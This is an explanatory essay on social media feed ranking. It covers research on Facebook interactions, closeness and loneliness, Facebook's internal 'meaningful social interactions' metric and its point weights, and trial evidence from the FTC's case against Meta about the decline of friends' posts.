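Both studies describe Facebook as it was from about 2009 to 2011. Interaction counts may have become harder to interpret since then, because they depend partly on which posts the ranking has shown people. If the feed stops showing Ana posts from Ben, she can't comment on them, and a model of this kind would estimate a weaker friendship as the count falls.

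### Blaming friends for missing posts

When a friend never appears in their feed, people can conclude that the two of them aren't close. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know that an algorithm chose what they saw. The researchers built a tool that showed each participant the difference between their feed and everything their friends had posted. Participants were most upset when the missing posts came from close friends and family. They had often assumed that their friends had decided to leave them out, and the paper's title quotes one such reaction.

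Hiding a post can therefore weaken a friendship as well as keep a friend from seeing the news. If Ana takes Ben's absence from her feed as a sign that he has lost interest, she may make less effort, and he has no way of knowing why. No engagement proxy records this kind of mistake. Eslami and colleagues asked people how they explained missing posts but did not follow the friendships afterwards, so the interviews don't show how often such a mistake changes a friendship.

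By the end of the study, most participants were satisfied with the feed's choices. When the researchers contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before they learned of the algorithm, and they were using Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. A platform could fairly cite this as evidence that people find its ranking tolerable after thinking about it, though people who have seen the hidden posts once can't keep checking for new ones.

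The finding that most users were unaware of the ranking dates from 2015, and far more people have probably heard of feed algorithms by now. But knowing that the algorithms exist wouldn't tell Ana whether Ben has stopped posting or the feed has stopped showing her his posts.

### Written messages, likes and broadcasts

The studies of closeness measure how much contact people have, but not whether it benefits them. In *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well‐Being depends on Communication Type*, Burke and Kraut (2016) compared kinds of contact. They surveyed 1,910 Facebook users three times, a month apart, about their moods, loneliness, life satisfaction and support from others. With the users' permission, Burke, who worked at Facebook, and Kraut linked the answers to Facebook's counts of what each person had done and received on the site in the month before each survey. They did not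 analyse any text.

The study separated three kinds of contact that an engagement total would add together. Comments, wall posts and other messages written specifically for the user were associated with improved well-being when they came from strong ties. Neither receiving one-click feedback, such as likes, nor reading posts that friends had written for a wide audience was associated with such an improvement.

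In *Online or offline* (2016), written for general readers, Burke and Kraut reported how large the differences were. People who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends scored 1–3% better on life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness. Their stress, depression and negative mood did not change. Comments from acquaintances were associated with smaller improvements of 0.5–1.5%. Reading more about acquaintances without talking to them was associated with a 1% rise in negative mood and no other change.

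Burke and Kraut call these effects "pretty small", but they also compare them with the effects of major life events. The gain from close friends' comments was roughly as large as the loss from an illness, and a third to a half as large as the loss from getting divorced or losing a job. Both descriptions can be right, because answers to such questions change little from month to month, even after a serious event.

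The most awkward finding for ranking is that a comment's value depended on who wrote it, which a formula that weights every comment equally ignores. The benefit also went to the person who received the comment. If Ana's feed shows her Ben's post and she writes him a few lines, we would expect, based on this study, Ben's well-being to improve rather than Ana's.

Broadcasts can still matter. Reading Ben's broadcast that he is moving home may do nothing measurable for Ana's mood, but she can't write to him about the move unless she has heard of it. The analysis counts reading and writing separately, so it credits any good that comes of the broadcast to the messages that follow.

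The study allowed for how each person felt a month earlier, which deals with lasting differences in cheerfulness but not with events during the month. If Ana gets engaged, she will be happier and fifty friends will write to congratulate her, so the comments will appear to have cheered her up. Carnegie Mellon University, where Kraut worked, therefore went too far when it announced that the method ruled out the possibility that happier people simply use Facebook more. The university did acknowledge that the study was not a randomized experiment.

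The averages also don't show how people differ. Burke and Kraut report that in their earlier work, talking with close friends was associated with less stress for most people but more stress for those who had recently lost a job. Reading the feed didn't make most people feel more connected, but it did for those who found face-to-face conversation uncomfortable.

Other panel studies have mixed results. In *Growing Closer on Facebook*, Burke and Kraut (2014) surveyed 3,649 users about 26,134 of their friends and found that communication on the site was associated with changes in closeness, even after accounting for contact in person, by phone and by email. Their study measured the state of a relationship, whereas the later panel measured mostly feelings. The longitudinal study *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well Being* linked Facebook use to lower well-being. These results don't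 necessarily conflict, since a person's total use can rise while the number of messages from close friends falls.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Recent work finds that heavy users of a platform are lonelier than light users, which suggests that time spent there is not a fair measure of benefit. *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement* (Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha, 2026), first posted in October 2025, used six months of logs from a German panel, covering 589 people's phones and 851 people's computers. Each month the participants answered three questions about loneliness, which give a score from 3 to 9.

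Participants who spent more time on social media were lonelier, even after the analysis controlled for total time online, age, income and relationship status. Time spent on news, games, shopping and other online activities was not linked to loneliness. But the association with social media was weak. If the coefficients are per hour of daily use, as the methods section implies, an extra hour a day was associated with a loneliness score about a tenth of a point higher.

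Wang and colleagues also compared the loneliest participants with those who had the lowest possible score, leaving out everyone in between. On phones, the lonely group spent 34.2 minutes a day on services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, against 16.6 for the others. They also spent more time on messaging services, 22.4 minutes against 15.8. This second difference suggests that engagement-based ranking is not the whole explanation, because WhatsApp and Telegram are mainly places to exchange messages with particular people and have no ranked feed at their centre. On computers, the lonely group made more visits a day, but shorter ones. (The paper gives the length of a visit in hours, presumably a slip for minutes.)

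The paper offers several explanations for the link between social media use and loneliness. Social media may take time away from meeting people, or other people's carefully chosen photographs may make users feel worse about their own lives. Lonely people may also use it to make up for a lack of close friends. The logs don't show which of these explanations is right, because they record which service a person used and for how long, but not what they saw or whether they wrote to anyone. Loneliness varied mostly between people and changed little in any one person from month to month. The main analysis doesn't separate these two kinds of variation, so it doesn't show whether a person is lonelier in the months when they scroll more.

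According to Dolan (2024), in *Study explores link between social media algorithms and loneliness*, Taylor and Choi surveyed 468 Instagram users aged 19 to 68 for their paper *Lonely Algorithms*. They asked whether the algorithm seemed to understand and support users' goals, or to ignore them. People who felt ignored were lonelier at every age. Younger adults who found the algorithm supportive were less lonely, but older adults who found it supportive were lonelier.

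Taylor and Choi then surveyed 155 students three times over four weeks. Students who were lonelier at one survey tended to find the algorithm less supportive at the next, but finding it supportive did not predict later loneliness. This suggests that loneliness affects how people see the algorithm more than their view of the algorithm affects their loneliness. However, four weeks is a short time for loneliness to change, and the surveys recorded only students' impressions of the algorithm, not how Instagram actually treated their friends' posts.

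If loneliness sends people to social media, heavy use can be a sign of need even when the platform helps. Burke and Kraut mention research in which people turned to Facebook when they were feeling low and felt better after reflecting there on their close relationships. A survey could find that heavy users are lonelier than light users even if time on the platform made each of them less lonely.

| | Loneliness without the platform | Hours a day | Loneliness with it |
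|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | 4 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

A survey that recorded only the last two columns would show that the heavier user is 2.25 points lonelier, or 1.5 points for each extra hour. This would suggest that the platform does harm, although it has helped both women, and Ana more. With other numbers, a platform that harms both could produce the same pattern.

Total minutes or visits on a platform are just as ambiguous. Ana's use might double because Ben has moved back and they make plans every day, or because Carla has moved away and Ana keeps checking for news of her. The two cases would differ in who was writing to whom, the distinction that mattered in Burke and Kraut's panel.

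Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers account for how lonely each person was at the start. It doesn't let them rule out the effects of events between surveys, such as a breakup that leaves someone both lonelier and more attached to their phone. None of these studies changed what a feed showed. Even a reliable estimate of how an hour on Instagram affects loneliness would average over hours spent in very different ways, and it wouldn't show whether a different ranking would have made the same hour better or worse.

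## Internal documents on Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric

Burke and Kraut linked better well-being to messages from close friends, but not to reading posts friends shared with a wide audience. In January 2018, Facebook cited research of this kind when it rebuilt its feed to optimize for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a metric that totaled points for users' responses to one another. A substantial comment earned thirty times as many points as a like. To account for relationships, Facebook gave fewer points to interactions between strangers.

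Most of what outsiders know about the metric comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which 17 news organizations then obtained. Many of the documents are staff conversations on an internal discussion board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. They are good evidence of what employees intended, tested and worried about, but weak evidence of how typical those worries were, because outsiders can't tell what is missing. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, released a series of notes explaining the metric but left out parts one and three as too sensitive. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021) reported that Zuckerberg complained of a "coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents",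 and he had a point about selection, though only Facebook could have published the rest.

### The decline in comments and posts

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as the paragraph and photo someone puts up when their dog dies, had been falling for years despite Facebook's efforts to stop the decline. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

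In public, Zuckerberg talked about well-being. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) quotes his announcement that product teams would switch their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have meaningful interactions. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall at first. In an internal training video, an employee gave two motives for the change, an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The two motives are compatible, but a company that adopts a metric partly to revive commenting will probably judge it by whether people comment more.

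Adam Mosseri, then head of the feed, explained that in 2016 the company had focused on people seeing more stories from friends, whereas the new aim was interaction, Quartz reported. This was a substantial change, because people can see a friend's news without responding to it and can respond to many posts that have nothing to do with their friends. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri promised to favour friends and family over public content, but his examples of posts that would rise included a news article or video that prompted a lot of discussion, as well as a friend asking for advice.

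### Setting the points in a month

Staff had little more than a month to choose the metric's weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report from October 2021, describes their note of 21 December 2017. They had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

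The team also drew on experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. As with LinkedIn's formula, a comment could therefore get a high weight without bringing two people closer.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, traced how the values changed afterwards. The table combines its figures with Metz's.

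| Interaction | Points in early 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | None reported |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, 1.5 in 2020, then 0 |
| "Love" or "sad" reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, 1.5 in 2020, then 2 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | None reported |
| RSVP to an event | 15 | None reported |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | None reported |

An interaction counted as "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. A single-character comment earned 15 points until late 2020, when Facebook stopped counting such comments.

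Hagey and Horwitz give different point values from Metz, with an RSVP at 30 points and a reply to an invitation at 5. Their list is undated and Metz's is for the first half of 2018, so both may be right. Merrill and Oremus say the angry reaction stopped earning points in September 2020, while the internal post Metz describes gives a planned date of around 1 October.

Facebook multiplied the points by a figure for the relationship: 0.5 for two people who only belonged to the same group and 0.3 for strangers. In simplified form:

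$$\text{MSI} = \sum_{\text{interactions}} \text{points} \times \text{relationship multiplier}$$

According to Just Security's summary of a complaint Haugen filed with the US financial regulator, the metric counted any interaction between two users, including a reply to someone's comment on a public post. Interactions between friends earned more points, but users didn't have to be friends for their interactions to count.

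In an invented example, Ben's friends respond to his news that he is moving home with 20 likes, 4 "love" reactions and 3 significant comments. Carla reshares an article arguing that cyclists should pay to use the roads, and her friends respond with 2 likes, 6 "angry" reactions and 5 significant comments. Two of those friends, who have never met, then exchange 20 significant replies. The multiplier for friends is 1 in this example.

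| Post | Likes | Reactions | Friends' comments | Strangers' replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's news | 20 | 20 | 90 | 0 | 130 |
| Carla's article | 2 | 30 | 150 | 180 | 362 |

The quarrel between two strangers scores higher than everything under Ben's post. The metric gives replies between strangers much less weight, but four of them still outscore one comment between friends, and people who are arguing usually reply more than once.

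### From comments to arguments

The points counted interactions that had already happened. To raise the total, Facebook had to predict which posts would draw interactions and rank them higher. A model can predict comments quite accurately without any information about why people write them.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble breaking through. That November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and domains. A provocative headline could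 produce both negative comments and clicks, so the finding doesn't prove that one causes the other, but it does show an incentive that any publisher could notice.

Reshares carried such posts further. If Carla reshares a political party's attack on its opponents and Ana likes it, the metric counts an interaction between two friends, although neither of them wrote the post. Facebook also used a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post's position in Ana's feed therefore depended partly on how strangers would react to it. Ben's news would gain almost nothing, because hardly anyone reshares a friend's house move. Facebook researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

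Publishers and political parties then adapted their posts. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

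None of these sources was neutral. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and some other sites lost far more (46% at Breitbart, 53% at the local news site Topix). The Shorenstein Center cites a much smaller early decline of 6% in Facebook traffic to publishers by February. Political parties have an incentive to blame an algorithm for their own bad behavior. Still, they were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries gave much the same account.

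Evidence from outside the company is consistent with the documents but can't isolate the cause. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, though the researchers called it "difficult" to know why. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed.

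### What Facebook measured after the launch

By the company's usual measures, MSI worked for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Favouring close ties therefore seems to have done some good, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed that benefit. In repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

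Reports differ on how MSI affected the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined, as Facebook had predicted. But Metz describes a November 2019 research note according to which MSI increased both revenue and the time users spent looking at their feeds during 2018. The two accounts may refer to different measures or comparison groups. The discrepancy matters because Zuckerberg later offered the lost time as proof of good faith. ABC News (2021) quotes him defending MSI as a change made "knowing it would mean people spent less time on Facebook".

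The same research note shows that Facebook judged MSI by its effect on usage, although it had introduced the metric for the sake of relationships. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mix of MSI and more video in 11 countries. Trial evidence shows how far video later displaced friends' posts. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions", meaning visits, and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

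### The fixes Facebook adopted and refused

Staff proposed remedies from 2019 onwards.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | Adopted; extent and effects unclear |
| April 2019 | Reduce "deep reshares", which reach people who neither friended nor followed the original poster | Adopted at some point in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
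| Late 2019 | Give "angry", "wow" and "haha" less weight than other reactions | Refused |
| Spring 2020 | Drop downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Drop it more widely | Refused as a broad change |
| Autumn 2020 | Stop counting angry reactions and one-character comments | Adopted |
| August 2021 | Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Tests expanded |

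The refusal in April 2020 is the most revealing, because a proposed fix to the MSI metric was itself judged by its effect on MSI. Early tests had shown that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts also reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". According to Haugen's complaint, internal teams expected removing the MSI model to cut misinformation by 30–50%. That figure is a projection, and Just Security noted that the documents behind the complaint were not public.

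The leaked Facebook document *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* announces a month-long trial of three ways to slow inflammatory posts in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. Staff would limit how fast a post could move along a chain of reshares, demote deep reshares, or drop downstream MSI for every kind of post. They liked these options because none required judging individual posts, and because Facebook's software for recognizing civic content missed a lot in those countries. But they intended the measures for crises, and planned to track their effects on MSI and visits as well as on misinformation.

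The angry reaction got the most press attention, probably more than it deserved. Reason (2021) objected that "love" had carried the same weight and that people used it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. People also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, so at the launch weights, angry reactions would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three buttons. In the invented case, setting the weight of anger to zero takes Carla's article from 362 points to 332, still far ahead of Ben's news, because most of its points come from comments.

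A global average can hide an effect concentrated in certain kinds of content. Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation. When the company stopped counting those reactions in its ranking, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals at around the same time, so those changes may explain part of the result. The documents also show that before settling on a weight of zero, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

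### The company's defence

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said that Facebook had run three tests at different strengths on a subset of users before launch. There is no reason to doubt this, but such tests could hardly have revealed the main problem. A Polish party has little reason to rewrite its posts while most of its audience still has the old feed. It changes them once everyone has the new feed, when no untreated group is left for comparison.

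In a statement published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, the company also pointed out that polarization had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed, and had fallen in other countries as internet and Facebook use rose. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it does not address the narrower complaint from Facebook's own researchers that the new weights rewarded parties for being nastier than they would otherwise have been.

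In written answers to the US Senate in April 2021, Facebook (2021) said that no single metric is decisive, and that it would not consider a change successful if it increased problematic content as well as engagement. Stepanov's memo from a year earlier is hard to reconcile with this, at least for downstream MSI. By August 2021 the company had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position on politics, and Lars Backstrom, its vice president in charge of ranking, acknowledged that engagement measures did more harm than good for such sensitive subjects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a later loss of news visibility to further changes in ranking.

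### Tone, adaptation and closeness

The count went wrong in three ways that are easy to run together, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

The metric ignored tone. "So glad you're coming home" and "You are a complete fool" have five words each, and between friends each would earn 30 points. "Thinking of you" is too short to count as significant. Reactions carry more information about feeling, but their meaning varies. An employee noted that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Facebook could have sorted comments by tone, and it did eventually treat reactions differently. Staff were wary of ranking emotions, and one pointed out that protests against corrupt governments may depend on posts that make people angry. Similarly, if Ana tells her friend Ben that lending his brother money again is a mistake, software would probably label her comment negative,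 though it may be the most useful thing anyone writes to him that week.

People also changed what they posted once Facebook rewarded comments. Staff had estimated the value of a comment from behaviour under the old feed, when fewer people had a reason to fish for comments. Some users commented with a single full stop to push posts up. Facebook added to the problem by setting high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, which helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast, according to an internal document. Filtering out hostile comments wouldn't stop pages from fishing for harmless ones, for example by asking followers to name their favourite pizza topping.

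Even if every comment were kind and nobody gamed the system, the total would not show whether an interaction had strengthened a tie. If an old classmate wrote "Hope you have a lovely day" on Ben's birthday each year, the comment would earn the full 30 points because the two are Facebook friends, although Ben might not recognize him in the street. The relationship multiplier was based on how two people were connected before the comment, so it did not measure whether the comment changed their relationship. Its categories were also broad, even though the 69,000 people surveyed had said that who wrote to them mattered most. Facebook did start asking users to list their closest friends, as it announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019).

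"Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee's presentation from May 2018, suggests that the problem starts earlier, when people decide whom to friend. The employee, who thought ranking was probably good overall, argued that a better algorithm makes "bad" friendships less bothersome because it hides posts from people with whom a user has little in common. Friending then comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday" rather than "I care about you", in the wording quoted by Cameron and colleagues, and people share less about themselves. Coworkers disagreed in the comments, and the argument is one employee's reasoning rather than a test result. But if it is right, a multiplier that treats all Facebook friends alike becomes less informative as the ranking improves.

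Facebook at least once tried to measure directly how its feed affects a relationship. Merrill and Oremus describe experiments in which Facebook showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether each pair kept communicating. One researcher hypothesized that Facebook could make relationships closer in this way. Merrill and Oremus do not report the result. Because the friends were chosen at random, the design could separate the feed's effect from existing closeness, which is impossible with total likes and comments alone.

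## Trial evidence on why friends' posts shrank in the feed

By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). In that November ruling, Judge James Boasberg found that Meta was not a monopoly. The trial also made public several experiments in which Meta changed what people saw in their feeds and measured the results mainly by minutes of use.

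The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had let the friends-and-family side of its own apps get worse because users had nowhere else to go. The court therefore had to consider why feeds showed fewer posts from friends. It was deciding whether the FTC had proved a monopoly, not whether the feed was good for people, so it could reject the FTC's claim that users wanted more posts from friends without finding that they didn't want more.

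### What the shares count

| Measure | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans' time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

The time shares cover the whole app, including Stories (posts that disappear after 24 hours) and Reels (short recommended videos, all of them unconnected content). The post shares cover only the main feed. A Meta document from January 2025 gives 25% instead of 15% for Facebook's feed, and the court suggested that the 25% might include posts that friends had reshared. If so, Ben's news about moving home would count towards both figures, but Carla's reshared article about cyclists would count only towards the 25%. The 15% figure is the better guide to how much people hear about their friends' own lives.

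The share of time Americans spent on friends' posts was still falling. Over the previous two years, it had dropped by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, which implies that it started at roughly 22% and 11%, respectively. Reels' share of time more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

Friends' share of viewing time can fall even when people see as much of their friends as before. If Ana spends 10 of her 50 minutes on friends' posts and then adds 25 minutes of Reels, the friends' share drops from 20% to 13%, although she still spends 10 minutes on their posts. The FTC made a similar argument in its *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), maintaining that Reels had mostly added time and that American users still saw dozens of pieces of friends' content a day. But the court cited a test in which Instagram users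 with Reels spent less time on the main feed, and marginally less on Stories, than users without it. Reels therefore replaced some other viewing, but the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from friends' posts, because the main feed also contains strangers' posts.

### Six causes

The court attributed the change to six developments. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, which made it easy to text a group of close friends instead of broadcasting to a thousand acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Recommendation algorithms became good enough to pick, from millions of videos, one a particular user would probably watch. Friend lists became outdated. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed built on recommended video, and Meta copied it by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Finally,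 people lost interest in posting publicly, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show.

Most of these are reasons to expect friends' posts to take up a smaller share of the feed under almost any ranking. Stale friend lists are a more complicated case. In a 2022 email thread, a Meta executive described many people's lists as "not filled with the people they want to hear from", and the court gave the example of "some guy they met at a party once". But a stale list can also include old friends who have lost touch, as Ana's would include Ben after six years away, and Levin and colleagues found that dormant ties can still be valuable. Most posts from old contacts may well be dull, as the court supposed, but a few are worth more than anything else in the feed.

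The move to private messages is better news for friendship. In 2018, people sent 63 times as many messages as posts on Facebook each day, and in Burke and Kraut's panel, the words associated with better well-being were those written for a particular person. But a message reaches only the people its sender thinks of. Ben would text his closest friends about his move, but Ana might hear of it only if he posted. The *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes an academic description of what the feed adds: "low-cost maintenance of relationships with broad networks". A group chat doesn't easily replace this, because members expect prompt answers and a large group soon produces too many messages.

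The drop in posting is also less complete than it sounds. On a given day, about 1 in 20 active Facebook users shares an original post in the feed, and about as many post a story. On Instagram, about 1 in 30 or 40 people post to the feed, and 1 in 6 or 7 to Stories. The FTC countered that more than 100 million Americans post on the two apps each month. The daily and monthly figures can both be true, because if everyone had a 1 in 20 chance of posting on any day, 79% would post at least once in 30 days.

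At that rate, if Ana had 150 friends who all used Facebook daily, seven or eight of them would post something original on an average day. Those posts are too few to fill a long feed, so strangers' posts would have to make up most of it, but they are enough to fill the top. The shortage can explain why friends' share of the feed is low, but not why Ana misses a particular friend's post.

### What Meta's experiments measured

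Meta had tested the value of friends' posts by changing people's feeds and recording how much they used the app. The court relied on several of these tests but did not discuss one from a 2021 presentation that remains redacted. The FTC's lawyer described it in general terms at trial. Feiner (2025) reported the exchange for The Verge in *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile*.

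| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% more friends' content in some Facebook users' feeds | Time on Facebook virtually unchanged |
| 20% less friends' content in others' feeds | Time on Facebook virtually unchanged |
| Reels for most Instagram users, none for a control group | With Reels, time up almost 50%, app opens up more than 10%, users about 5% less likely to stop using Instagram |
| A change that led Facebook users to share more original content | Time, daily app opens and the "meaningful social interactions" score all fell; amounts redacted |
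| No advertisements for a small group of Facebook users | Time up 7% |

The court took the 20% test as evidence that users don't much want additional friends' posts. That may be right. Facebook presumably already showed people the friends' posts it expected them to like best, so the extra ones would have ranked lower. If Ana had already seen Ben's news, the additional post might have been a former colleague's photo that interested her less.

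But the change was small. If 15 posts in every hundred come from friends, 20% more means 18. And there is a mathematical reason to expect little effect on time, whatever the posts are worth. Let *T*(*f*) be the time people spend when friends supply a share *f* of the feed, and let *f\** be the share that maximizes it. The curve is level at its peak, so for a small change δ in either direction,

$$T(f^*+\delta) \approx T(f^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,T''(f^*)\,\delta^2$$

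where *T″* is negative and δ² is tiny. With invented numbers, suppose Ana spends 40 minutes a day when friends supply 15% of her feed, and loses 0.01 minutes times the square of each departure from 15, in percentage points. Moving to 12% or 18% then costs about five seconds. Moving to 45% costs nine minutes.

A platform that had already tuned its feed to maximize time would therefore see the same flat result as Facebook. The court found that Meta's goal is to get people to spend as much time as possible on its apps. At the share of friends' posts that maximizes time, Ana's welfare could still be rising steeply with each additional one, and a test that measured only minutes would not detect it. The flat result doesn't prove that this was happening, because it would look the same if she were indifferent to seeing more of her friends' posts.

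The time people spend in the feed may also barely change when it gains or loses something they care about. Ana might scroll for her whole bus journey whether or not she sees a post about Ben's move. The test without ads offers a rough comparison. The court accepted that users dislike ads, yet removing all of them raised time spent by only 7%. It concluded that the dislike is slight, and fewer than 0.01% of European users had bought the ad-free version, which supports that view. Even so, if removing all ads changes time spent by only 7%, a 20% change in friends' posts could matter to users and hardly affect how long they stay.

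In the 20% test, showing people somewhat more of their friends' content barely reduced viewing time, so Meta had little engagement-related reason either to do it or to refuse. The Facebook presentation that reported the test described increasing friends' posts as "almost impossible" while public posting was declining, but the test had evidently found more friends' content for at least some users. Doing the same for everyone, year after year, may have been much harder.

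The Reels results are stronger evidence for the court's view. Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had changed time spent by close to 48%. Time rose by 48% while opens rose by 10%, which suggests that the average visit became about a third longer. Longer visits may reflect moreishness rather than value, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The increase in opens and the lower chance of quitting are harder to dismiss, because people decide to open an app before its next video can hook them.

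The experiment compared Instagram with and without Reels, not strangers' videos with an equally well-made way of following friends. People in the control group, who didn't have Reels, could watch similar videos on TikTok, so some of the difference probably reflects where people watched rather than how much they wanted to. Most of their friends did have Reels, and may have been posting less or sending each other videos that the control group couldn't get in the same form. The control group's experience was therefore not the same as using Instagram before Reels existed.

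The redacted test is the most interesting of the group, but it has the fewest details available. Matheson, the FTC's lawyer, suggested that people who had seen all their friends' posts might not come back, giving Facebook fewer chances to show ads. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, pointed out that people also opened the app less often and that the interaction score fell. The other explanation in Feiner's report is that users were missing content they cared about even more, such as posts from a support group. Fewer visits could mean that Ana had caught up with her friends or that she was bored. To tell which, we would need to know whether she felt satisfied and whether she had contacted anyone.

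### Surveys against behaviour

Users told Meta they wanted more posts from friends. An internal review from October 2021, quoted by the FTC, listed friends' content among the "top complaints on Feed" and noted that people wanted posts from a wider range of friends. In early 2022, executives acknowledged that friend sharing was still a big asset but said "we're not investing as much in it". The FTC also cited a 2024 Pew survey in which over 90% of Facebook users and over 80% of Instagram users said they came to keep up with friends and family.

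The court accepted that users reported wanting more friends' posts but said that "their actions tell a different story". It compared these users to photographers who say they prefer Kodak film but readily buy other brands. In economists' terms, the court gave more weight to users' revealed preferences than to their stated ones. It added that Meta had no reason to hide posts that would attract users, especially since Reels carried fewer ads than the main feed and reduced the company's revenue in the short term.

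This is a good answer to the accusation that Meta knowingly gave people what they didn't want, but a weaker one to the possibility that Meta was mistaken about what they wanted, because both the company and the court judged this largely by people's use of the app. The film comparison is also imperfect because a photographer can see both boxes on the shelf, while Ana can't choose a post from Ben that the feed never showed her. Her choice also doesn't account for what Ben would gain from a reply.

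The surveys have problems too. People who ask for more friends' posts may be imagining news they care about, and then receive posts they don't. Showing the same five people 20% more often would also not satisfy someone who wants posts from a wider range of friends. The court noted that survey answers about why people use each app were mixed. In one survey, 51% of TikTok users said they went there to watch videos posted by their friends, about as many as said they went for recommended videos.

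The FTC also relied on Meta's sentiment surveys, in which people say whether Facebook and Instagram care about their users, whether they are good for the world, and how satisfying they are to use. Scores had fallen over the years. Curtis Cobb, who ran the surveys, testified that they mainly measured the brand's reputation. Scores rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they varied between countries where people used the same apps but read different news. The biggest fall followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over Facebook's failure to protect users' data. The court concluded that any information about quality was "drowned in noise".

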